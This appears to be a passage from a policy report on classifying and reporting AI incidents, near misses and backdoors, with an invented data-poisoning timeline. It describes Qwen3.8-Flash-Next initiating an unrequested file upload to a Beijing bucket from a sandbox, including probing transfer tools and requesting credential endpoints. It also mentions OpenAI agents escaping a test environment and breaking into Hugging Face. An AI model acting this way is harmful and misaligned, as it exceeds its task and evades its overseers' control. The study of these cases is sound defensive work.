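The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, just as it does harm, but defines it narrowly. Atherton and McGregor require that the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that something independent of the system then broke the chain. For example, it is near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A "built-in safeguard functioning as designed" doesn't qualify, so it usually isn't near harm when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down.

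The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has its own near-miss category in Article 6(5). It covers events that were prevented and events that simply did not materialise, so an attack can be a near miss whether it failed because a filter worked or by luck. Because NIS2 is a security law, the harm avoided is a compromise of data or systems, and nobody needs to have come close to injury.

### Five places where an attack can stop

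Suppose the invented developer's crawler reaches the poisoned pages in December 2025 and a filter rejects them. Under NIS2 this looks like a near miss. The database would probably have no record of it, since no model was trained on the pages. The OECD's definition could still cover the pages as a hazard, because they remain online and another developer may collect them. The developer may never know about the attempt, because filters also reject pages for being repetitive or badly written, and nobody reads through the rejects to find the ones an attacker wrote.

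Now suppose the filter lets the pages through, but the developer trims its dataset to save money and happens to cut them. Chance is independent of the system, so this event meets the part of the database's test that an attempt blocked by a filter fails. The developer with the worse defences therefore comes closer to having an incident on its record. It probably still wouldn't get one, because the database also requires an AI system to have played a part, and no model had done anything yet. How near the miss was also depends on the number of pages. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so losing 400 pages by luck would be a much nearer miss than losing 40.

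If the pages do reach training and auditors find the backdoor in April 2026, a few weeks before release, the security and harm-based tests give different results. The attacker has already altered the model, so in security terms it has been compromised and "near miss" is too weak a label. Under the US federal definition, this is an incident. But no customer has used the model, so under the OECD definition it is a hazard. Atherton and McGregor presume that errors which stay inside testing are not incidents, and an editor would probably file the backdoor as an issue.

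The fourth case is the variant of the invented timeline in which the developer releases the model and removes the backdoor before the trigger occurs. The labels stay much the same as for a backdoor found before release, even though customers could have triggered this one on any of the 178 days between release and confirmation. An editor might go further and call it near harm if harm was close and an outsider found the backdoor, for example two days before a date that would have triggered it. An AI case resembling xz, which an engineer at another company found by luck, would have a stronger case for that label than a backdoor found in a scheduled audit.

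Finally, the trigger could occur on 9 September and make the model try to send a customer's files to the attacker, but something could block the transfer. How the database classifies this depends on what blocked it. If the developer's own output filter caught the files, there is no near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. If the customer's firewall, bought from someone other than the developer, stopped them, the event could be an incident, because the firewall is independent of the model. It could also be an incident if the transfer failed because the attacker's server was down that day. The customer was in the same danger in all three cases, and no files reached the attacker in any of them.

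| Where the attack stops | Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Atherton and McGregor, for the AI Incident Database | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter rejects the poisoned pages | Hazard, if the pages could still plausibly lead to harm | Probably no record | Near miss |
| The developer accepts the pages but drops them before training | Hazard, on the same condition | Probably no incident | Near miss |
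| Auditors find the backdoor before release | Hazard | Issue | More than a near miss, because the attacker has altered the model |
| The developer removes a released backdoor before it fires | Hazard | Usually an issue | More than a near miss |
| The trigger fires but something blocks the output | Hazard | Incident if the block was independent of the system, otherwise usually an issue | Near miss for the files, more than that for the model |

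The entries in the NIS2 column depend on whose systems are being assessed. A customer who never installed the model has suffered no compromise, even if the developer has.

### A working safeguard or a failed step?

The database's rule does not settle how to classify some blocked attacks. In their advice on security cases, Atherton and McGregor allow an attempted exploit to count as near harm even if it fails. Sources must show that the attack put a real target in credible danger, and that an outside intervention, an unrelated circumstance or a "failed step" averted the harm. They add that editors should not treat every blocked probe this way. When a firewall blocks an upload, a safeguard has worked and the attacker's step has failed, and these two descriptions point to different classifications.

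The two passages are consistent if "failed step" means the attacker's own failure, such as a mistyped address or a server that had gone offline. Atherton and McGregor probably meant this, though they don't define the phrase. On that reading, an attempt can count as an incident if it fails through the attacker's error or bad luck, but not if the defender's safeguards stop it.

The boundary of the system is also unclear. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and an organisation's routines. A developer's regular audit would then be part of the system, and a backdoor it caught would count as a safeguard's success. Yet the worker who cuts the robot's power counts as external, and so does a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, although stopping suspicious payments is presumably part of that employee's job.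 An editor could defend treating the audit as either internal or external. The record would be more useful if it included whatever stopped the event, so that readers who draw the boundary elsewhere could reclassify the event.

### The Qwen upload

In October 2026 a blocked upload raised these problems with a real model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released with open weights. The model had been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 24 August, and users had downloaded it more than three million times, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, was testing it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software.

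Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* made the episode public on Monday 26 October. A Ukrainian news story, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), dates the test to the previous Friday.

The task came from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting a malicious script that someone downloads with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs. Instead, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a file to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would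 use no tools.

Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the file contained only a short test string, without the folder listing or the network settings. The request failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere warned that from a developer's laptop with ordinary network access, it would have reached the server before anyone noticed. That is probably right, but the server would have received only the test string.

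Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. The company calculated that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls in that time. That projection is very rough. If Cohere saw the behaviour only once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40 times lower than the observed rate to more than five times higher.

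To find out what had set it off, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23 and 36 per cent of them requested a special address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere read as an attempt to grab credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. These percentages measure how the model finishes a network command that somebody else has started, not how often it would start one.

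Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own test, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. The replays began after the test string and before the destination, so the model only had to fill in where the file should go. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the model produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. In another experiment, which started from an earlier point, swapping the order of two tools in the model's check of what was installed was enough to change how often it went on to write a network command with curl.

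Check Point acknowledged that both experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool. Wes stresses that the experiments therefore can't measure how often a fresh task leads to an upload nobody asked for.

### Backdoor or training quirk

The varied destinations are evidence against a backdoor built to steal data. A thief needs the files to reach an address they control, and a model that names 52 hosts in 64 attempts would send most of them elsewhere. The original bucket may not have been real either. Franzen queried it on the day Cohere published and got an error indicating that it did not exist, though someone could have deleted it after the test.

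The upload attempt has a plausible innocent explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's regularly stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Cohere offered this as one of two possibilities, the other being deliberate design, and said it couldn't tell which was right. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training. The article also describes a sceptic who went through the raw traces Cohere released and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

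Some security specialists suggested instead that the model was trying out the activity it had to detect, as a human analyst might. This explanation is weaker because the rule concerned downloading and running a script, whereas the model uploaded a file.

The normal result on the second run adds less to the evidence against a backdoor than it might seem, even though a trigger in the prompt would have been there both times. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, later training left some backdoors working only about 7 per cent of the time, and a backdoor like that would usually fail to activate on a second run. The trigger might also have been in the model's own reasoning, which differs from run to run. According to a report that Cornelißen cites, the reasoning on this occasion included an earlier conversation that had never taken place.

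The rarity of the behaviour doesn't rule out a backdoor, but no positive evidence supports one. A habit left over from training is a much likelier explanation for the upload, and it requires no attacker. A comparison with other companies' models would help to settle the question, because if they also sometimes use their makers' servers, the Alibaba address is very weak evidence of a backdoor. Cohere published no such comparison. It also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since it sells models to governments and used the same post to promote its own. That doesn't make its logs false, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test from the beginning.

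### Recording an event with an unknown cause

Wes proposes separating four claims that the headlines combined: initiation, destination, transmission and intent. The model initiated an upload that nobody had requested and addressed it to a named bucket on Alibaba's cloud. Nobody has established that anything was transmitted, and the intent, if there was any, is unknown. A record that keeps these claims separate can be accurate now, and an editor who later learns the cause only needs to fill in the entry for intent.

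The OECD's "hazard" is the best fit among the available labels, because an agent that uploads files unasked could plausibly leak something important one day. Intent isn't part of the definition, so the editor doesn't have to guess whether the agent learned the behavior from an attacker or from a badly designed exercise.

The upload belongs among the issues in the AI Incident Database, because it happened in a test and the sandbox was there to stop such uploads. The sandbox did not prevent any harm, since the file held nothing worth stealing, so the event was not near harm even if the sandbox counts as independent because it was Cohere's and the model was Alibaba's. The lack of anything worth stealing also makes the upload a doubtful near miss under NIS2. The case for near harm would be much stronger if the file had contained a customer's password and the model had been doing real work.

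Such a record should mention a backdoor only as a suspicion and name whoever suspects it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculative motives out of descriptions, and to revise or reclassify a record if later reporting undermines it. The record can give 23 October for the event and 26 October for its disclosure, but it can't give an insertion date because there may have been no backdoor.

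If someone eventually proved that the model had a backdoor, someone must have inserted it before the 24 August release. The October test still wouldn't count as activation, which requires real use. It would mark the earliest publicly known date on which anyone had grounds for suspicion.

### Whether to report attacks that fail

Nobody has shown that an attacker planted anything in Qwen, so the case is not a documented attempt to poison a model. The public is least likely to hear about attempts that fail. A developer whose filter rejects poisoned pages has no harmed customers to notify or broken product to explain. If it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether attackers rarely try or filters usually work.

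Developers have an unusually good reason to tell one another about blocked poisoning attempts. The poisoned pages stay on the web after one crawler has rejected them, and the next developer's filter may be worse. A single report could protect every developer that has not yet trained on the pages, while the fix is still to delete some files rather than retrain a model, as it would be after 10 February in the invented timeline.

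The Qwen case also shows that others can learn a lot from a harmless event. Cornelißen observes that Cohere noticed the upload only because it was looking at blocked calls. After Cohere published its traces, outsiders could examine them, and within three days Check Point had cast doubt on the idea that the destination was fixed. Meanwhile, users who worried about the model could cut off its network access, which is sensible whatever the cause.

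The main practical objection is volume. To use invented numbers, if a developer collects a billion pages in one crawl and its filter marks one in 10,000 as possibly malicious, the crawl would produce 100,000 flags. That is about seven times as many events as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted in the OECD's entire monitor. Most of the flags would be spam, and the few real attacks would be very hard to find among them. This is a good reason not to report every flag, but less of a reason to ignore a case in which a person has read the pages and concluded that someone deliberately placed them there.

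Reporting can also make a careful developer look bad. If two companies collect the same poisoned pages, and one catches and reports them while the other unknowingly trains on them, the totals will show one event at the careful company and none at the careless one. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates without knowing the underlying exposure, but a customer choosing between suppliers may do so anyway. The exclusion of working safeguards keeps the catch off the careful company's incident record, but it also keeps information about attacks that good defences stop out of the database. A separate category for near misses would keep that information without adding to the incident count.

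People who favour reporting often point to aviation, where confidential schemes collect close calls separately from accidents and offer some protection to those who report their own mistakes. A similar scheme would suit a batch of rejected pages well. The developer could share the web addresses and the suspected trigger anonymously, since other developers don't need to know whose filter caught the pages. They would need to keep the trigger among themselves, because another company may already have trained on the pages, and publishing the phrase would let anyone activate the backdoor in that company's model. Juniper's announcement created a similar risk.

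Confidentiality works less well for a suspected backdoor in a model that people already use. If Cohere had left out the model's name, it would have spared Alibaba an unproven accusation, but the people running Qwen wouldn't have known to check their own logs. They needed the name and a description of the upload, but not a theory about who was behind it.

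## Which event starts a reporting deadline

Cohere chose when to publish its account of the Qwen upload, and did so three days after the test. A company with a legal duty to report has a deadline. The time it has depends partly on the number of days allowed, but more on which event starts the count.

The rules below come from AI law, cybersecurity, finance, health care and nuclear power. Some may not cover AI developers, so each result for the hypothetical developer assumes that the rule applies.

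### Fifteen days from what?

The EU and California both use 15 days as their main deadline for AI incidents. On the invented timeline, that deadline could end on any of these dates:

| Starting event | Date | Fifteen days end on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 |
| First firing | 9 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Suspicion | 12 October 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
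| Confirmation | 26 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Learning of the past firing | 6 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 |

These are plain counts of calendar days. (21 November is a Saturday, and some laws would move the deadline to the Monday.)

A deadline that ran from training would have expired 229 days before anyone suspected anything, and one that ran from the backdoor's first activation would have expired 18 days before. A developer can't report what it doesn't know, so neither insertion nor activation works on its own as the starting event, even if one of them is the right date for the incident. The rules below all start the deadline from some kind of knowledge instead, but they differ on what a company has to know.

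### Harm first, then awareness

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries.

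An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm on the Act's list: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights. Confirmation on 26 October therefore does not start the deadline, because the developer knows that the backdoor exists but not that it has caused any of these harms. The deadline could start on 6 November at the earliest, and only if the backdoor's activation in September caused such a harm. The report would then be due by 21 November, or by 16 November for a death and 8 November for a disruption of critical infrastructure. In the variant where the trigger never fires, there is no deadline.

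The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would set an even higher threshold for fundamental rights, making an infringement reportable only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale. The theft of one customer's files is probably an incident under the OECD's definition, but it might not be reportable under the draft. The draft takes a broader approach to causation, which includes indirect causes. For example, a system indirectly causes harm if it misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, so a backdoor that misled a doctor in September could qualify.

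The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing the guidance. It opened a consultation on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Act was amended in July 2026.

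That amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On the most natural reading, the duty to report is in force but doesn't yet apply to any systems. Most systems already on the market when the classification rules take effect will stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly, so the invented model, released in May 2026, might never come under Article 73.

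### Discovering an event on a list

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most powerful models (frontier models), starts its reporting deadlines at discovery. Under its reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

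This looks like a rule built on the discovery view, but the developer has to discover an event on the law's list, and the list is narrow. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four entries:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
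- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the first three require actual harm and that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

The first entry nearly describes a backdoor, since an attacker has modified the weights, arguably without authority, but the modification becomes reportable only when it injures someone. The fourth entry requires no injury, but most backdoors would fit it badly. Passing tests while hiding a behaviour sounds deceptive, but without the trigger a backdoored model is only giving its ordinary answer. A model that detected its developer's monitoring and behaved well only while monitored would fit much better.

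For most backdoors, SB 53 therefore works like a harm-based rule. Its 15-day reporting period would start on 6 November at the earliest and end on 21 November. If the backdoor itself were on the list, the period would start at confirmation and end on 10 November.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report this, because the break-in injured nobody, did limited financial damage and might not have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published a summary anyway. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, write that OpenAI also informed European regulators, and they consider the event reportable under EU law. A backdoor that has never activated is almost certainly not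 on California's list, since even this break-in may not be.

### A breach of security, with or without harm

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code includes the AI Act's deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days and adds one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The five-day deadline would end on 31 October if counted from confirmation, or on 11 November if counted from when the developer learned that the backdoor had fired.

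It's unclear whether a breach that has caused no harm starts the five-day deadline. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. The five-day tier could either add security breaches to that list or only shorten the deadline for breaches that cause a listed harm. The first reading is probably closer to what the drafters wanted, since stolen weights are dangerous long before anyone misuses them, but a developer whose backdoor has caused no harm could defend the second.

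Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, is clearer. An incident is severe if it has led, or is "capable of leading", to the introduction or execution of malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. It is also severe if it could weaken the product's protection of important data or functions. A backdoor like Zhang's, which made an agent run an attacker's command, meets this test on the day someone inserts it, but Gaperon-8B's switch into French does not meet it.

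The deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month. If the invented developer became aware on 26 October, its warning would be due on 27 October and its notification on 29 October. The same dates would apply in the variant, so the Act's rule is the clearest example of a duty to report a backdoor that never activates.

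The Act has a separate duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. It starts when the manufacturer learns of a vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited, according to reliable evidence. The log search of 6 November might supply that evidence, and the developer would then have to send a second warning by 7 November. But if a user typed the trigger by accident, no malicious actor exploited the vulnerability, and this duty might not start even though the model did the same damage.

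A company with only 24 hours to act needs to know whether suspicion counts as awareness. Under European data protection authorities' guidance on data breaches, a company becomes aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data. By that standard, the reproduced behaviour of 26 October would start a deadline, but the flag of 12 October would not, since it could easily be a false alarm. The Commission's draft on Article 73 also discusses when a provider becomes aware, but a draft gives a developer only limited protection if a regulator later disagrees.

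### When the company decides, and when it should have known

For companies that sell shares to the US public, the deadline instead starts when the company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, the company then has four business days to disclose the incident. An incident need only jeopardise the company's systems or information, so a backdoor that never activated could require disclosure, for example if replacing the model would cost most of a year's profit.

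If the invented developer decides on the day of confirmation that the backdoor is material, its disclosure is due on 30 October. If it waits for the log search and decides on 6 November, the disclosure is due on 13 November, because the 11th is a federal holiday. If its lawyers deliberate until 16 November, the disclosure is due on the 20th. The four-business-day deadline can therefore shift by three weeks depending on when the company decides that the backdoor is material.

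The SEC anticipated this and required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. One of its examples of unreasonable delay was a board committee postponing its meeting past the time it normally takes to convene. Waiting 11 days for a log search is probably reasonable, because investors would care whether anyone had used the backdoor, but waiting for a third legal opinion probably isn't.

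The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, gives a company much less control over the starting event. Its rule on breaches of patients' information treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. The organisation must then notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days.

Suppose the September firing sent patients' records to the attacker. If a diligent company would first have known of the breach on 6 November, the 60 days end on 5 January 2027. But suppose a security tool raised an alert about a strange transfer on 9 September and nobody read it. If a diligent company would have read and understood the alert that day, the 60 days end on 8 November, two days after the developer actually learns of the breach.

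The rule also counts what any employee or agent knew, apart from the person responsible for the breach. This could matter a good deal for AI services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. If a customer told a support worker in September that the model had sent records to a strange address, that report might have started the deadline, even if it never reached the security team.

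### How nuclear plants report hidden faults

Nuclear regulators have spent decades dealing with faults that stay hidden until an inspection finds them. A backup pump may be unable to start for months without anyone noticing, because it is needed only when something else fails.

The US nuclear reporting rule, 10 CFR 50.73, covers this case directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 version requires a plant's operator to submit a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Reportable events include any condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job, so the operator may have to report a faulty pump even if it was never needed. A single faulty component is generally exempt if a working duplicate could have done its job. The rule applies only to events that occurred within the three years before discovery. A companion rule requires a telephone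 call within hours for more urgent events.

The Commission's guidance, the third revision of NUREG-1022 (2013), explains what counts as discovery. If a technician sees a problem and an engineer reviews it only later, the 60 days run from the day the technician saw it. The guidance allows an operator time to evaluate a condition that nobody had recognised before, but the evaluation should take no longer than the danger justifies.

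The guidance also has a convention for dating the fault itself. If a routine test finds a defect, the operator assumes it arose when it was found, unless there is firm evidence, such as the equipment's history or the cause of the failure, that it arose earlier. The date matters because a plant's licence lets it run with certain equipment out of service only for a limited time. A fault that began today and takes a day to repair may not break any rule, but the same fault may be a violation if it began months ago. Under the guidance, finding the same defect in several valves is a sign that the defects developed over time.

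For a backdoor, the evidence usually rules out that assumption immediately, because a stored model doesn't drift or corrode as a valve does. If the developer can show that the file its auditors tested in October is identical to the one it finished on 10 February, the backdoor must have been there in February. A developer with poor records could still use the nuclear convention by recording the discovery date and marking it as an assumption.

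The longer deadline also gives the developer more time to investigate. If the 60 days run from the first suspicion, the report is due on 11 December, by which time the developer has confirmed the backdoor, searched its logs and learned that the backdoor fired in September. A 15-day deadline from the same suspicion ends on 27 October, one day after confirmation, when the developer could say only that it knew of no use of the backdoor.

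The comparison has limits. A technician who sees that a pump won't start has better evidence than an auditor with a scanner score. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, each with a licence and on-site government inspectors, and no AI developer has comparable supervision. An attacker can also activate a backdoor on purpose, so a 60-day deadline with no earlier warning would be far too long for a dangerous one. Still, the nuclear rule shows that a regulator can require reports of hidden faults that have hurt nobody, even when it isn't known when each fault began.

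### What each starting event rewards

Any reporting deadline that starts with discovery gives a company some reason not to look for backdoors. The strength of that reason depends on when the company stops looking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit costs $200,000, one model in 200 has a backdoor, the audit always finds it, and reporting a backdoor costs the developer $10 million in lost sales. Before the audit, the expected cost of having to report is $50,000, which makes auditing a quarter more expensive. That might deter a company that was already reluctant to audit.

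Suppose a scanner flags the model, and such flags are right 18 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of 1,000 models. The expected cost of having to report rises to $1.8 million. A developer that closes the investigation as inconclusive avoids that cost, at least for now, so it has a much stronger incentive to stop looking on 13 October than it had before the audit.

Harm-based deadlines also give a developer a reason not to look for harm after it confirms a backdoor. On 26 October the invented developer knows that it has a backdoor but owes no report under Article 73. Only evidence of harm could create a duty to report, and that evidence is most likely to be in the developer's own logs. If the developer repairs the model and lets the old logs expire on schedule, it may never have to report anything.

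Reporting an incident can harm the provider. Under Article 73, authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a provider's notification, and Latham & Watkins note that these can include a recall. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine does little to deter a company that has deliberately avoided learning of the incident. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one or none.

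But a developer also has good reasons to look. Someone may be using a backdoor to steal from its customers, and the developer would be worse off learning this first from a plaintiff's lawyer. Rules that start the deadline at discovery therefore probably don't stop many companies from auditing. More likely, they lead companies to stop early, after flagging a problem or repairing it, when they can tell themselves that it is solved.

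Determination rules have a different weakness, since they reward slow classification. The hypothetical developer gained three weeks by taking longer to decide, without hiding anything. Prohibiting unreasonable delay helps, but a regulator can enforce that only afterwards, by reconstructing who knew what and when.

Imputed knowledge, the approach of the health-privacy rule, starts the deadline when a company should have known about the problem, so the company can't delay the deadline by deliberately not looking. But a company that realises in November that it should have known in September may already be late, which gives it a reason to keep quiet or to argue that nobody could have known. Nobody has settled what reasonable diligence means for backdoors, either. Existing scanners miss whole classes of trigger, so a developer that ran one good scan and found nothing may have been diligent and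 still have a backdoor.

Starting every deadline at suspicion would remove the incentive to close an investigation early. But if only 18 per cent of flags were correct, regulators would receive between four and five false alarms for every real backdoor.

### Better starting events

Nuclear operators must test safety equipment on a fixed schedule, so they can't avoid discovering a broken pump by leaving it alone. An AI rule could similarly require companies to audit a model before release, finish investigating any flag within a set time, keep logs for a fixed period, and search them once the trigger is known. If a company skipped a step, the rule would treat it as knowing whatever that step would have revealed, which is a narrow form of imputed knowledge.

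A skipped model audit is easier to reconstruct than most missed inspections, because anyone with a saved copy of the model can run the audit later. If the developer skipped its audit in April 2026 and the same test on the same file finds the backdoor in October, that is good evidence that the audit would have found it in April. A skipped search of the logs is harder to reconstruct once the logs are gone, so proving what it would have found would depend mainly on the fixed retention period.

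Staged reports deal with the conflict between speed and accuracy. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires three stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later when full reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The invented developer could be required to send its first notice within a few days of confirming the backdoor, stating only that the model has a backdoor, what it does and that nobody yet knows whether it has been activated. The notice would take perhaps an hour to write and would reach customers' regulators while the model was still in use.

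An early notice can also free the developer to make repairs. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates and overwritten training data as examples. A developer that wants to retrain its model in October would do well to save a copy and send the notice first.

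Companies will report earlier if the first notice does them less harm. The Commission has said that a report under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, which doubts whether this will hold in practice. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law. Both measures help, but neither would protect a developer from a customer who learned of the backdoor by other means.

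The remaining gap is in the rules for updating a report. A notice sent on 30 October would be out of date a week later, when the developer found the September firing in its logs. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers more after its first report "may" amend it, so it could leave the old notice uncorrected. The SEC requires an amendment within four business days if information missing from the first filing becomes available. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. If the developer had first reported on 31 October, its update would be due by 28 November, 22 days after it learned of the firing, unless the firing was a serious incident with its own deadline.

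Three weeks is a long time for a regulator to believe mistakenly that a backdoor has never fired. A separate, short deadline starting at the first known firing would be better, whoever set off the trigger. If that deadline were 72 hours, the hypothetical developer would have to correct its report by 9 November. The second report would only need to add when the backdoor fired, what the model did and which customers it affected.

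## How records date and count a hidden compromise

Regulators can ask for a second report when the facts change, but a public database usually stores one main date for each incident. Its editors have to choose that date and decide how many incidents a backdoor counts as. Both decisions affect any later claim that backdoors are becoming more or less common.

### One date per incident

Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database to work down a list and use the first date that the sources support:

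1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date harm first occurred, if the episode was ongoing
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the main source.

If the backdoor's September firing in the invented timeline sent a customer's files to the attacker, the incident is dated 9 September, although no editor could have entered it before November. The list ranks a known harmful event above the start of a series, so the date stays the same even if an editor sees the whole attack as one series that began with the training in February or the poisoned pages of the previous November.

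Suppose instead that the surviving logs showed that the theft had happened but not when. The editor might then use 12 October, when the audit first raised suspicion, or the day a newspaper reported the theft. The recorded date of the same attack would move by a month or more because of a gap in the logs. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to explain such a fallback in a note, but this helps only if people who download the dates to draw a chart also read the notes.

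If the trigger never fires, the backdoor is at most an issue, not an incident. The record would have no harmful event to assign a date to, so it would show only when somebody published a report about the backdoor.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, reviews more than 750 incidents and lists "temporal ambiguities" among the main problems. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident could have started when the faulty components entered the decision process, but nobody knows exactly when that was. The end is also unclear, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens.

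A backdoor that activates once is easier to date than the Dutch case, if the logs survive. One that gradually worsens a model's reasoning, like the design Imu and colleagues tested, would be much closer to the Dutch case. Paeth and colleagues add that even the company that ran the system can't establish some facts, for example because it has lost the logs, so compulsory reporting wouldn't fill every gap.

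### Several dates per incident

Security specialists often record several dates for each incident. Verizon's *How to read this report* describes VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, as a framework for collecting the details of security incidents consistently. Its documentation, VERIS's *Response*, lists five milestones, which fit the invented timeline fairly well:

| Milestone | What it marks | Invented timeline |
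|---|---|---|
| First malicious action | The attacker starts acting against the victim | 3 November 2025, if posting pages that any developer might collect counts |
| Initial compromise | An information asset first loses confidentiality, integrity or availability | 10 February 2026 |
| Data exfiltration | Private data first leaves the victim's systems | 9 September 2026, if the firing sent out files |
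| Discovery | The organisation first learns of the incident | 26 October 2026, or 12 October if suspicion is enough |
| Containment or restoration | The organisation stops the damage or restores normal service | Not specified |

The five dates in VERIS don't include one for a backdoor that fires without stealing anything. If the trigger made the model give a customer dangerous advice on 9 September, and the developer learned of this on 6 November, neither date would have a place in the list. Someone using VERIS for backdoors would need to add a milestone for each.

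For statistics that need a single date, VERIS recommends using the date of the initial compromise, which for a backdoor means insertion. It requires only the year, so that organisations can share records without identifying themselves. In the invented case, training, firing and discovery all fall in 2026, so a record with only the year would not show how far apart they were.

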